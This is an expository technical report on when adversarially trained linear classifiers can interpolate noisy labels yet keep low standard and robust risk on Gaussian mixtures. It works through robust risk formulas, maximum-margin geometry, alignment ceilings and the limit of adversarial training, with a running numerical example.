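# When adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and stay robust

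## The data, the attacker and the two kinds of test error

A linear classifier assigns an input x, a vector of d numbers, to one of two classes. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products. With w as the vector of weights, this sum is the inner product w·x, called the input's score. The classifier predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training uses n labeled examples to choose w.

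Some of those labels are usually wrong. In experiments, large deep neural networks fit noisy training labels perfectly and still predict well on new data, as Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik recount in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025). This contradicts the textbook advice to avoid a w that reproduces every label, on the grounds that a rule that copies the errors should predict badly. Researchers call the phenomenon benign overfitting, and theorists have since proved that it can occur in several simpler models, including linear classifiers.

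A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can flip a neural network's prediction. The usual defence, adversarial training, fits the classifier to the worst permitted alteration of each training example. It is hard to determine whether a network can fit wrong labels under such alterations and still resist attacks on new inputs. For a linear classifier on artificial data, a short geometric argument gives much of the answer.

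### Two clouds of points and some wrong labels

The artificial data come from a mixture of two clouds. A fair coin picks the true class y, either +1 or −1, and the input is then

x = yμ + ξ,

where μ is a fixed vector, the signal, and ξ is random noise with independent coordinates of mean zero. Inputs of class +1 scatter around μ, inputs of class −1 around −μ. A second, biased coin then swaps the label for the opposite one with probability η, the label noise rate, which lies below one half. The learner sees x and the possibly swapped label. Plain bars, as in ‖μ‖, stand for ordinary Euclidean length, so the two centres lie 2‖μ‖ apart.

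Hashimoto and colleagues use these independent flips. Chen, Cao and Gu, in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, use a slightly more general noise model, which allows any mechanism that leaves the inputs unchanged and gives a wrong label with total probability at most η, even one that mislabels some inputs more often than others. Independent flips are a special case, and the exact formulas below require them.

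No classifier can have a test error below η. A classifier that misses the true class with probability e disagrees with the recorded label when it misclassifies a correctly labelled input or correctly classifies a mislabelled one. These cases have total probability (1 − η)e + η(1 − e), which equals η + (1 − 2η)e and is smallest at e = 0.

A classifier interpolates if the score of every training example has the same sign as its label, even when the label is wrong. This is easy with more weights than examples. If the inputs are linearly independent, the n equations "score of example i equals label i" have a solution w for any labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that w has picked up the signal. Hashimoto and colleagues call overfitting benign when a classifier interpolates with high probability and its test error also converges to the lowest possible value. The error converges along a sequence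 of problems in which n, d and usually ‖μ‖ change together, and most of the theory is about which sequences lead to benign overfitting.

### The worst alteration of a score

The attacker knows the classifier, the input and its label, and may add to the input any vector δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation radius. Size here means the p-norm ‖δ‖_p, which is the p-th root of the sum of |δ_j|^p over the coordinates. It gives the sum of the absolute changes at p = 1, Euclidean length at p = 2, and the largest absolute change at p = ∞.

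*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of test error. Standard risk is the probability that the classifier misclassifies a new, unaltered example. Robust risk is the probability that at least one permitted perturbation δ makes it misclassify the example. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, robust risk is at least as large as standard risk.

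For a general classifier, finding the worst δ is a hard search. For a linear one it takes a single inequality. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality bounds that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm. Some δ of size ε always attains the bound, so the largest harmful shift the attacker can cause in the score is ε‖w‖_q, whatever x is. Its effect on the error depends on its size relative to the random spread of the score, which is proportional to ‖w‖_2, so the useful number is the ratio b = ε‖w‖_q/‖w‖_2.

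| Attack | Worst alteration | Shift of the score | Range of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2, Euclidean | length ε along the direction of w | ε‖w‖_2 | always ε |
| p = ∞, every coordinate | ε on each coordinate, with signs taken from w | ε times the sum of the absolute weights | ε to ε√d |
| p = 1, total change | the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight | ε times the largest absolute weight | ε/√d to ε |

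The choice of w does not affect b when the attacker is Euclidean, but it has a large effect when the attacker can change every coordinate by a small amount. In that case, a classifier that spreads its weight evenly over a million coordinates has a shift a thousand times as large, relative to its noise, as one that uses a single coordinate.

### The exact robust risk

Now let the noise be standard Gaussian, with variance one in every coordinate. Let the alignment a be the inner product of μ with the unit vector w/‖w‖_2. Dividing the score by ‖w‖_2 changes no prediction, and the true class times the rescaled score is a + g, where g is a single standard normal variable, however large d is.

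A correctly labelled example survives the attack only if its rescaled score lies on the right side of zero by at least b. It fails when a + g < b, which has probability Φ(−(a − b)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a mislabelled example "right" means the wrong class, and the classifier counts as correct only if it would predict the wrong class under every permitted δ. It fails when −(a + g) < b, with probability Φ(a + b). Weighting the two cases gives

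robust risk = (1 − η)Φ(−(a − b)) + ηΦ(a + b).

With b = 0 this is the standard risk, which simplifies to η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−a).

To compare the robust risk with η, replace Φ(a + b) by 1 − Φ(−(a + b)). The excess over η is then (1 − η)Φ(−(a − b)) − ηΦ(−(a + b)). Because b is not negative, Φ(−(a + b)) is at most Φ(−(a − b)), and so

(1 − 2η)Φ(−(a − b)) ≤ robust risk − η ≤ (1 − η)Φ(−(a − b)).

The left side is positive, so the robust risk never falls below η. For a fixed η below one half, both sides go to zero exactly when a − b grows without bound. The corresponding condition for standard risk is only that a grows without bound.

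A classifier can have a low standard risk and still be useless under attack. When η = 0.1 and a = 3, the standard risk is 0.101. The robust risk is 0.12 if b = 1 but rises to 0.55 if b = 3, which is worse than the 0.5 risk of always predicting the same class. Raising both a and b to 30 brings the standard risk almost exactly to 0.1 but leaves the robust risk at 0.55.

The formula is exact only for Gaussian noise, but the same two quantities also bound the error for other kinds of noise. For any uncorrelated noise with unit variance, a lemma of Hashimoto and colleagues bounds the standard risk by η + (1 − η)/(2a²) when a is positive. For sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's, Chen and colleagues bound the robust risk by η plus a term that shrinks exponentially in (a − b)² when a exceeds b.

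### The best achievable a − b

Somebody who knew μ could choose w to make a − b as large as possible. The answer is a distance. Collect all permitted alterations into a ball, the set of vectors z with ‖z‖_p ≤ ε, and suppose μ lies outside it. For a unit direction u, the loss b is the largest value of u·z over the ball. For any single z in the ball, therefore,

a − b ≤ u·μ − u·z = u·(μ − z) ≤ ‖μ − z‖.

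The tightest such bound comes from z₀, the point of the ball nearest to μ, and equals the Euclidean distance D from μ to the ball. No direction can exceed this bound, and the direction from z₀ to μ attains it. This is because the ball is convex, so none of its points lies further along that direction than z₀.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that, on correctly labelled data, no classifier has a lower robust error than the best linear rule through the origin. The attacker can subtract z₀ from every input of class +1 and add z₀ to every input of class −1, regardless of the classifier. The altered inputs then form two Gaussian clouds centred on μ − z₀ and −(μ − z₀), and no classifier can separate them with an error below Φ(−D). The best linear rule reaches exactly Φ(−D), so both the rule and this attack are optimal. *Adversarial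 risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the general principle that the optimal transport cost between the two classes determines the smallest possible robust error.

Label flips barely change this result. Suppose a classifier has robust error e on correctly labelled data. It can be robustly correct on a flipped label only if it gets the true label wrong on the unaltered input, which happens with probability at most e. Its robust risk with flips is therefore at least η + (1 − 2η)e. Since e is at least Φ(−D), the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach lies between η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−D) and η + (1 − η)Φ(−D).

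For a Euclidean attacker, the point of the ball nearest the origin lies on the line from the origin to μ, so D = ‖μ‖ − ε. The best direction is μ, whatever the radius. Dobriban and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the fact that, among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when thickened by ε. They conclude that the attacker in effect shortens μ to length ‖μ‖ − ε. With equally frequent classes and Euclidean attacks, the ideal classifier therefore involves no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A trade-off appears when one class is more common than the other, because the best threshold then changes with ε. When ε reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier does better than guessing under attack.

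If the attacker can instead change every coordinate by up to ε, the point of the attack ball nearest to μ is μ with each coordinate capped at size ε. Each coordinate of the signal therefore shrinks by ε, and any coordinate smaller than ε disappears, so the best direction now changes with the radius ε. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the coordinates that disappear would all be useful without an attacker, which makes them a simple model of non-robust features.

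### An adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, turned the distance D into a general measure of difficulty. They define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as r = 2D. The factor 2 comes from the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the distance between the two class centres. They also allow correlated noise, and then use its covariance to measure the distance.

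The best robust error depends on how the signal μ is spread across coordinates, not only on its length ‖μ‖. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 6/√d, and the signal has length 6. If the signal is spread evenly, every coordinate equals 6/√d, so the attacker can erase it completely and the best robust error is one half. If the whole signal is in one coordinate, the best robust error is Φ(−(6 − 6/√d)), which approaches about one in a billion for large d (the paper rounds it to 10⁻⁸). Without an attacker, the two problems are equally easy.

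Having fixed the yardstick, Dan and colleagues asked how fast a learner can approach the optimum from n examples. Their method estimates the mean and covariance from the data, finds the point of the attacker's ball nearest to the estimated mean, and uses the difference as the ideal rule would. Its robust risk exceeds the best possible by at most the order of

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n

with high probability. The exponential is the height of the normal curve at r/2, which is how steeply the error responds when a − b falls slightly short of D. In the other direction they proved that every method has some signal of ratio r on which its excess is at least of order e^(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · d/n, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as r grows. The two rates agree up to lower-order factors in r. The lower bound rests on the same lazy attack as before: by shifting the classes towards each other, the attacker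 makes the robust problem at least as hard as an ordinary problem with signal-to-noise ratio r, and for ordinary problems the lower bound was already known.

A simulation by Dan and colleagues shows what goes wrong when a learner ignores the attacker. The inputs have 50 dimensions, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. Dan and colleagues set 49 coordinates of μ to exactly 0.1 and made the remaining one larger. A rule that averages the labelled inputs converges to the direction of μ, and its excess robust risk levels off above zero however many examples it gets, while the excess robust risk of their own rule goes to zero. By the formula above, if the large coordinate is 1.1, the direction of μ gives a − b = 0.84 and the best direction gives 1, so the averaging rule's robust error stays near 0.20 when 0.16 is possible.

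A Euclidean attack of radius ε raises the exponential term from e^(−‖μ‖²/2) to e^(−(‖μ‖ − ε)²/2), an increase by a factor of e^(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2). As Dan and colleagues note, that factor stays bounded if ε is at most a constant divided by ‖μ‖, but it can be exponential in d when both ‖μ‖ and ε are large. When some labels are wrong, this increase may matter little, because the exponential term may be negligible compared with η with or without an attack.

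The rates do not apply to classifiers that interpolate noisy labels. Dan and colleagues assume correct labels, and their bound is informative only when d is small compared with n. The overfitting studied here needs d much larger than n, where the estimated covariance matrix is not invertible. D is still the benchmark, because it depends on the data distribution and the attacker, not on the training method.

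### One example to carry through

To keep them comparable, the later cases all use n = 100 training examples, d = 1,000,000 coordinates, a signal of length ‖μ‖ = 40, a label noise rate of η = 0.1, and standard Gaussian noise. About ten of the training labels are therefore wrong. A typical noise vector has length √d = 1,000, so each input is about 25 times as far from the centre of its class as that centre is from the origin. Along the direction of μ, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1, while the signal is 40.

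The best possible standard risk is therefore 0.1 + 0.8Φ(−40), where the second term is smaller than 10⁻³⁴⁹. Against a Euclidean attacker of radius ε, the distance D is 40 − ε, and the lowest achievable robust risk stays within 0.00003 of 0.1 up to ε = 36. It is between 0.118 and 0.121 at ε = 38, and one half at ε = 40. These figures assume that μ is known. A learner with a hundred examples has to find the direction of μ from the data, and the alignment it reaches while fitting the ten wrong labels is much smaller than 40.

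## Without an attacker: when fitting noisy labels is harmless

When nobody alters the inputs, the error on the Gaussian mixture depends only on the alignment a. The alignment need not be close to its maximum, ‖μ‖, because the standard risk is already within a millionth of η at a = 5. So a classifier can fit every wrong label without harm if the direction it learns from n examples has an alignment of more than a few units.

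### Noise vectors that hardly overlap

The inner product of two independent noise vectors is a sum of d terms with mean zero and variance one, so its typical size is √d. Each vector has squared length close to d, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/√d. In high dimension, the noise vectors of a training set are therefore nearly orthogonal to one another. In the running example, d = 1,000,000 and a typical cosine is 0.001. Among the 4,950 pairs of training examples, the angle furthest from a right angle differs from it by about 0.2 degrees. The noise vectors are just as close to orthogonal to μ.

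Each training example's noise vector ξ_i is nearly orthogonal to every other input, whether that input is in the training set or new. Adding cξ_i to the weights changes example i's score by about cd, but it changes any other input's score by only about c√d, which is a thousand times less when d is one million.

Suppose first that the classifier starts as the unit vector in the direction of μ, so its alignment is 40. The ten mislabelled examples then have scores of about 40 on the wrong side of their labels. To move one of them across zero, we must add a multiple of that example's noise vector, and this multiple has length about 40/1,000 = 0.04. Ten such corrections, at right angles to one another, have a combined length of 0.13. The weight vector grows from length 1 to 1.008, and the alignment falls from 40 to 39.7. The classifier now fits every label, and its standard risk is still practically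 0.1.

In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2021) compare the weights on irrelevant coordinates to slack variables, which absorb constraint violations in an optimisation problem. Training can use those weights to fit the wrong labels while the weights on the relevant coordinates still predict the true class.

A real learner does not know μ. The simplest substitute is to multiply each input by its label and average the results. Because ten of the hundred labels are wrong, the average contains 0.8μ, which has length 32, plus the average of a hundred noise vectors, which has length √(d/n) = 100. The learned direction is therefore mostly noise, and its alignment is only 12.2. It still fits all hundred labels, because each example's own noise adds d/n = 10,000 to its score in favour of its label, while the signal adds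 or subtracts only 1,280.

Most of the fall from 40 to 12.2 comes from estimating μ. Even with a hundred correct labels, the average would have an alignment of only 14.9.

When ‖μ‖ is 40, an alignment of 12.2 means the learned direction is about 72 degrees from the ideal one. Such a classifier can still be nearly perfect because a new input has independent noise in a million coordinates, and hardly any of it falls along one fixed direction. Chatterji and Long call this a "wisdom of the crowds" effect. If a hundred independent experts are each right with probability 3/4, a majority vote stays more than 95% accurate even if 25 of the experts' votes are reversed.

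### The maximum-margin classifier in an idealised geometry

Many directions fit all the labels. Most of the theory concerns the maximum-margin classifier, the separating direction whose smallest distance to a training point is largest, because gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges to it. Write ỹ_i for the recorded label of example i. Up to scale, the maximum-margin classifier is the shortest w that satisfies

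ỹ_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i,

and its margin γ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, equals 1/‖w‖.

There is no general formula for this w, but there is one when three conditions hold exactly: the noise vectors are orthogonal to one another and to μ, each has length √d, and a fraction η of the training labels is wrong. The derivation below is this report's own, although Hashimoto and colleagues study the same geometry using a different method.

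Let s = w·μ. On a correctly labelled example the signal contributes s towards the required 1, so the noise part of the score has to supply 1 − s. On a mislabelled example the signal counts against the label, and the noise part has to supply 1 + s. When s lies between 0 and 1, the shortest w supplies exactly these amounts. Its components are at right angles, so their squares add up:

‖w‖² = s²/‖μ‖² + (n/d)[(1 − η)(1 − s)² + η(1 + s)²]
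= s²/‖μ‖² + (n/d)(1 − 2(1 − 2η)s + s²).

The first term is the cost of using the signal, and the second is the cost of fitting each example through its own noise. Let ρ = n‖μ‖²/d be the signal ratio. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = (1 − 2η)ρ/(1 + ρ),

and substituting this value back gives the training margin and the alignment:

γ = √(d/n) / √(1 − (1 − 2η)²ρ/(1 + ρ)), a = sγ.

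In the running example, ρ = 0.16, so s ≈ 0.110, γ ≈ 105 and a ≈ 11.6. The standard risk exceeds 0.1 by less than 10⁻³⁰, although the classifier fits ten wrong labels out of a hundred.

The margin is much larger than the alignment. Every training point lies 105 from the boundary on the side of its recorded label, while a new input lies about 11.6, give or take 1, from the boundary on the side of its true class. Nearly all of the training margin comes from memorised noise, which a new input does not share.

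Real noise vectors are only nearly orthogonal, but treating them as orthogonal causes little error here. For Gaussian noise, the n × n matrix of their inner products, divided by d, has eigenvalues between about (1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))², which here are 0.98 and 1.02. The number of wrong labels matters more. With seven wrong labels instead of ten, the alignment would be 12.5, and with thirteen it would be 10.6.

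The maximum-margin classifier does slightly worse than the plain average because it gives mislabelled examples more weight. An example's coefficient in w is proportional to 1 + s if its label is wrong and 1 − s if it is right, so mislabelled examples get 1.25 times as much weight here. The average weights all examples equally and is the limit of very strong ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared length of w. However, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, identify regimes where the interpolating classifier has a lower error than ridge-regularised ones.

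### The first bound with wrong labels

Chatterji and Long proved the first bound of this kind for finite n and d. Their theorem covers sub-Gaussian noise and the same general kind of label noise that Chen and colleagues allow. For a sufficiently large constant C and a failure probability δ, it requires

- d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ),
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) and n ≥ C log(1/δ),
- η ≤ 1/C.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the maximum-margin classifier then has standard risk at most

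η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c is another constant. If n stays fixed while ‖μ‖ grows like d^β with β above 1/4 and at most 1/2, the bound converges to η.

The proof follows gradient descent on the exponential loss, which converges to the same classifier. Each step adds every input to the weights, multiplied by its label and its current loss, so a few mislabelled examples could dominate the later updates if their losses stayed much larger than the rest. Chatterji and Long rule this out. If the inputs were exactly orthogonal and equally long, the losses would fall independently and at the same rate. For nearly orthogonal inputs, they show that the largest loss stays within a constant factor of the smallest throughout training. The correctly labelled majority therefore keeps pushing w towards μ. Comparing this push with the growth of ‖w‖ gives an alignment of at least a constant times ‖μ‖²/√d,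 and squaring it gives the exponent.

That last comparison is loose. It bounds the length of a sum of n vectors by the sum of their lengths, which is about n√d when the losses are equal. The sum of nearly orthogonal vectors has length only about √n·√d. Using this smaller figure would raise the alignment by a factor of √n and the exponent by a factor of n. In the running example, ‖μ‖⁴/d is only 2.56 and the constant c is unknown, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing, even though the classifier's excess risk is below 10⁻³⁰. The extra factor of n would turn 2.56 into 256.

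The condition that d exceed n² comes from allowing for the worst case, in which the n inner products of one example with the others all have the same sign and add up to about n√d. The argument works only if this total stays below d. With random signs, the total would be about √(nd), and d would only have to exceed n. Chatterji and Long suspect that their requirement can be weakened.

### The sharper exponent with correct labels

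Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, recovered the missing factor for data without label flips. For independent noise coordinates of variance one, they require ‖μ‖ ≥ C, d ≥ Cn² and d ≥ Cn√(log n)·‖μ‖. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the maximum-margin classifier then has standard risk at most

exp(−C′n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d)).

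Wang and Thrampoulidis get the same exponent for Gaussian noise but need only d ≥ Cn log n instead of d ≥ Cn². Their condition is weaker because they use exact properties of Gaussian matrices that other sub-Gaussian noise lacks.

With enough dimensions, every training point lies exactly on the margin. Wang and Thrampoulidis were the first to prove this for Gaussian mixtures, and both papers rely on it. The inequalities ỹ_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 then all hold as equalities, so the maximum-margin classifier is the shortest solution of n linear equations. That solution has an explicit formula, which both papers analyse directly instead of following gradient descent. In the idealised geometry, every training point lies on the margin whenever s is between 0 and 1.

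At η = 0 the idealised formulas reduce to

a² = n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d),

which is exactly the published exponent apart from the constant. Cao and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds for Gaussian noise in two regimes. When d is much larger than n‖μ‖², the risk is at least of order exp(−C′n‖μ‖⁴/d), and when n‖μ‖² is much larger than both d and n, it is at least of order exp(−C′‖μ‖²). The idealised a² has the same two limits, n‖μ‖⁴/d for small ρ and ‖μ‖² for large ρ.

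The fourth power appears because ‖μ‖ enters a twice when the signal is weak. When ρ is small, the average of the training inputs combines a signal of length ‖μ‖ with noise of length √(d/n), so the cosine between the learned direction and μ is about ‖μ‖√(n/d). Multiplying this cosine by ‖μ‖, the distance of a new input's class centre from the origin, gives a ≈ ‖μ‖²√(n/d). This exceeds 1 once ‖μ‖ exceeds (d/n)^(1/4), which is 10 in the running example. The signal exceeds the noise in the learned direction only once ‖μ‖ passes √(d/n) = 100, where ρ = 1. When ‖μ‖ is between 10 and 100, the learned direction is mostly noise, but the classifier still predicts well.

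Without flipped labels, the classifier "overfits" only in a weaker sense. The two clouds overlap, so a few training inputs may fall on the wrong side of the best boundary, and an interpolating classifier must fit those too. With ‖μ‖ = 40, this almost never happens. A fixed fraction of wrong labels is a harder test because that fraction does not shrink as the clouds move apart.

Cao and colleagues also allow noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The total variance must then be large to keep the noise vectors nearly orthogonal, but the error bound depends on the sum of squared variances, which can be much smaller. If n is fixed and the variance in the k-th of d directions falls off as k^(−α), the condition for a vanishing risk when α is below 1/2 is that ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4 − α/2). For α between 1/2 and 1, it is enough for ‖μ‖ to grow without bound, however slowly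 compared with d. Many weak noise directions thus let the classifier fit each training label with little harm to its predictions on new examples.

Adding useless coordinates of full strength eventually hurts. Chatterji and Long simulated inputs whose coordinates were −1 or +1, with s₀ informative coordinates and the rest coin flips. They used 100 training examples and a label noise rate of 0.1, and every run fitted the training labels perfectly. In one experiment, each informative coordinate agreed with the true class with probability 0.6, and the number of coordinates d went up to 3,000. The test error approached the noise rate when s₀ grew as d^0.55 or d^0.65, but stayed constant when s₀ grew only as √d. In this model ‖μ‖² is proportional to s₀, so ‖μ‖⁴/d stops growing exactly when s₀ grows as √d. They cite a theorem by Jin that learning is impossible at that rate, even with correct labels,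 in a closely related model with a fixed number of examples. The threshold therefore does not seem to be caused by interpolation.

### Why a stronger signal stops helping

With wrong labels the idealised alignment has an extra term. Rearranging the formula for a gives

1/a² = [d/(n‖μ‖⁴) + (1 + 4η(1 − η))/‖μ‖² + 4η(1 − η)n/d] / (1 − 2η)².

The first two terms vanish as the signal grows, but the third does not contain μ at all. For η above zero and large ρ, the alignment therefore levels off near

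(1 − 2η)√(d/n) / (2√(η(1 − η))),

however strong the signal. For the n, d and η of the running example this ceiling is 133. The table keeps n and d fixed and varies only the signal.

| ‖μ‖ | ρ | a with correct labels | a with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 70.7 | 48.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 995 | 131 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 133 |

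In the first row, the standard risk with wrong labels is 0.27, while a classifier that used the true μ would reach 0.1, so overfitting there is not benign. In the second row, the risk is already 0.101. Wrong labels lower the alignment by roughly a fifth to a third up to ‖μ‖ = 100, after which the two columns diverge.

The formula for ‖w‖² shows why. When the signal is strong, s²/‖μ‖² is close to zero, so this term adds almost nothing to the squared length. With correct labels, the classifier can then set s close to 1 and fit all the examples through the signal, with almost no use of their noise. With wrong labels, every increase in s makes the mislabelled examples harder to fit. The best compromise is s = 1 − 2η, which leaves a squared length of 4η(1 − η)n/d however strong the signal is. Each mislabelled example then has (1 − η)/η times the weight of a correctly labelled one. In the example,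 this ratio is nine, so the ten wrong examples and the ninety right ones have equal total weight.

Part of this ceiling comes from maximising the margin, but interpolation alone already imposes one. In the idealised geometry, any w with positive s that fits a mislabelled example must have a noise part larger than s on that example. Counting only the ηn mislabelled examples gives ‖w‖² ≥ s²/‖μ‖² + ηns²/d, and hence

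a ≤ 1/√(1/‖μ‖² + ηn/d).

For a large signal, the right side approaches √(d/(ηn)), or 316 in the example. No interpolating classifier can have a higher alignment than this. At a fixed noise rate, the alignment can therefore grow without bound only if d/n does.

### The phase transition for noisy labels

Earlier theorems with wrong labels could not detect this ceiling, because they required d to exceed a multiple of n‖μ‖², which keeps ρ small. Hashimoto and colleagues removed that restriction. For noise with independent, equally strong coordinates, their bound on the standard risk is

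η + c/(1 − 2η)² · (ηn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

These are the same three terms as in the idealised 1/a², up to constants. For ‖μ‖ well below √(d/n), the last term dominates, and wrong labels change little in the bound except the constant. For ‖μ‖ well above √(d/n), the bound with correct labels keeps falling as 1/‖μ‖², while the bound with wrong labels levels off at a multiple of ηn/d. Hashimoto and colleagues call this change a phase transition. To rule out an artefact of a loose upper bound, they also proved, under stronger assumptions on the noise, upper and lower bounds on the risk with the same three terms.

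They explain the ceiling geometrically. Multiplying each input by its recorded label places the correctly labelled examples around μ and the mislabelled ones around −μ, and the maximum-margin classifier has to keep both groups on the same side of its boundary. As μ grows, the groups move further apart, and w has to turn closer to perpendicular to μ. The classifier still works because w keeps a small component along μ. In the idealised case, its alignment stays near the ceiling, which is large when d/n is large.

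For Gaussian noise, the ceiling on alignment hardly affects standard risk, because an alignment of 133 gives practically the same risk as an infinite one. The ceiling matters more when the noise has heavy tails. If the noise has only finite variance, the general bound from Hashimoto and colleagues' lemma allows excess risk of up to (1 − η)/(2a²), which is about 0.000025 at a = 133 and does not fall as the signal grows further. The ceiling becomes a serious problem for Gaussian data too once an attacker's radius grows along with ‖μ‖.

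The phase transition does not move the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting. Hashimoto and colleagues show that for Gaussian noise with a fixed noise rate and d much larger than n², overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖ grows faster than (d/n)^(1/4) and not benign if ‖μ‖ grows no faster than that. In this regime, the third term, ηn/d, is already negligible.

Their argument also works under weak assumptions about the noise distribution. The coordinates need only slightly more than two finite moments, and the noise vectors may differ widely in length, as long as their directions are nearly orthogonal. However, their general condition requires a larger dimension. For independent coordinates with a finite fourth moment and no random rescaling of the noise vectors, it requires d of order n³ instead of n². Simulations in their supplement suggest that benign overfitting fails when the noise has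 fewer than two finite moments, but they do not prove this.

### Adding a bias term

All of these results concern boundaries that pass through the origin, but practical classifiers usually add a constant to the score, which lets the boundary shift. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extended the theorems of Hashimoto and colleagues to this case by appending a 1 to every input and taking the maximum-margin classifier of the longer vectors.

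The new coordinate is the same for every example, so it adds 1 to the inner product of every pair of noise vectors and makes them slightly less orthogonal. This is negligible in the running example, where those inner products are typically around 1,000 in size, but it can matter when the total variance of the noise is small. For noise vectors without random rescaling, and a fixed failure probability, Kondo's extra condition is that the total variance be at least of order n² when the labels are correct and the signal strength is moderate, and at least of order n²/η when some labels are wrong. The condition for wrong labels is stricter at low noise rates because the proof requires the departure from orthogonality to be small compared with η.

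When all noise coordinates have equal variance, the total variance is d, and the conditions of Hashimoto and colleagues already require more than the extra condition does. The signal threshold also stays at (d/n)^(1/4), so the bias term does not change the asymptotic result. With unequal variances, the extra condition can be stricter. Kondo notes that it is sufficient but not necessary, and may only reflect how the proof bounds the effect of the constant coordinate.

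## The classifier that adversarial training converges to

Ordinary gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier. Adversarial training runs gradient descent on altered examples, so it could converge to a different classifier. For a linear classifier, the worst alteration has an explicit formula, so we can identify the limit exactly.

### Gradient descent on altered examples

In each round of adversarial training, the algorithm finds the permitted alteration of each training example that raises the loss most, then takes a gradient step on the altered examples. Most of the theory uses the exponential loss, exp(−ỹ w·x), which is close to zero when the score w·x is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the recorded label ỹ.

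Write z_i = ỹ_i x_i for the labelled input, so that w fits example i when w·z_i is positive. The worst alteration lowers w·z_i by ε‖w‖_q, so the training loss becomes

L_ε(w) = (1/n) Σ exp(−w·z_i + ε‖w‖_q).

Let v be the attacker's best move of size 1, the vector with ‖v‖_p = 1 and w·v = ‖w‖_q. The attack replaces every z_i by z_i − εv, with the same v for all examples. With step size τ, the gradient step is

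w ← w + (τ/n) Σ ℓ_i (z_i − εv), where ℓ_i = exp(−w·z_i + ε‖w‖_q).

This step ignores that v depends on w. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, justify this with Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient of a maximum over alterations equals the gradient with the maximising alteration held fixed.

Training usually starts at w = 0, where altering the inputs doesn't change any score, so the first step uses the unaltered examples. All losses are equal at that point, so the step produces a multiple of the average labelled input. In the running example, this one step of adversarial training is enough to fit all hundred labels, including the ten wrong ones. The classifier still fits them under Euclidean attacks on the training inputs up to a radius of about 80.

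This report uses p for the attacker's norm and q for its dual, as Chen and colleagues do. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) swaps the two letters, so its "ℓ_q perturbation" is a p-norm attack here. It also writes c for the radius. Charles and colleagues study only Euclidean attacks, write α for the radius, and use q for an unrelated exponent.

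### The robust maximum-margin problem

Li and colleagues proved that, if some linear classifier fits every example under attack, the weight vector grows without bound while its direction converges. The limit is the robust maximum-margin classifier, the unit direction that maximises the smallest training score after the worst alteration:

maximise min_i w·z_i − ε‖w‖_q over all w with ‖w‖_2 = 1.

Up to scale, the same classifier solves a constrained problem:

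minimise ‖w‖_2 subject to w·z_i − ε‖w‖_q ≥ 1 for every i.

To see the equivalence, suppose a unit vector has worst score m > 0. Dividing it by m gives a vector of length 1/m that satisfies every constraint, so a larger worst score means a shorter solution. The solution is unique because the constraints define a convex set, which has only one shortest vector. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary maximum-margin problem.

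Gradient descent converges to this classifier because of the exponential loss. As w grows, the examples with the smallest scores under attack have exponentially larger losses than the rest, so they contribute nearly all of each gradient step. The limiting direction is therefore a positive combination of the vectors z_i − εv for only those examples, which is the optimality condition of the constrained problem. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, state the same limit for a wider class of losses, including the logistic loss.

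The convex hull of the labelled inputs z_i is the set of all their weighted averages. By the minimax theorem, the robust maximum-margin direction is the direction of the shortest line segment from the attacker's ball of radius ε around the origin to this hull, and the segment's Euclidean length equals the largest worst score. The best direction for a known μ came from the same construction, with the single point μ in place of the hull.

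### Euclidean attacks leave the limit unchanged

For a Euclidean attack, q = 2 and every unit vector has ‖w‖_q = 1, so the attack lowers the worst score of every direction by the same amount, ε. The ranking of directions does not change, and the best one is still the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, though its worst score falls from γ to γ − ε. Li and colleagues note that this classifier is already the most robust one against Euclidean perturbations of the training data.

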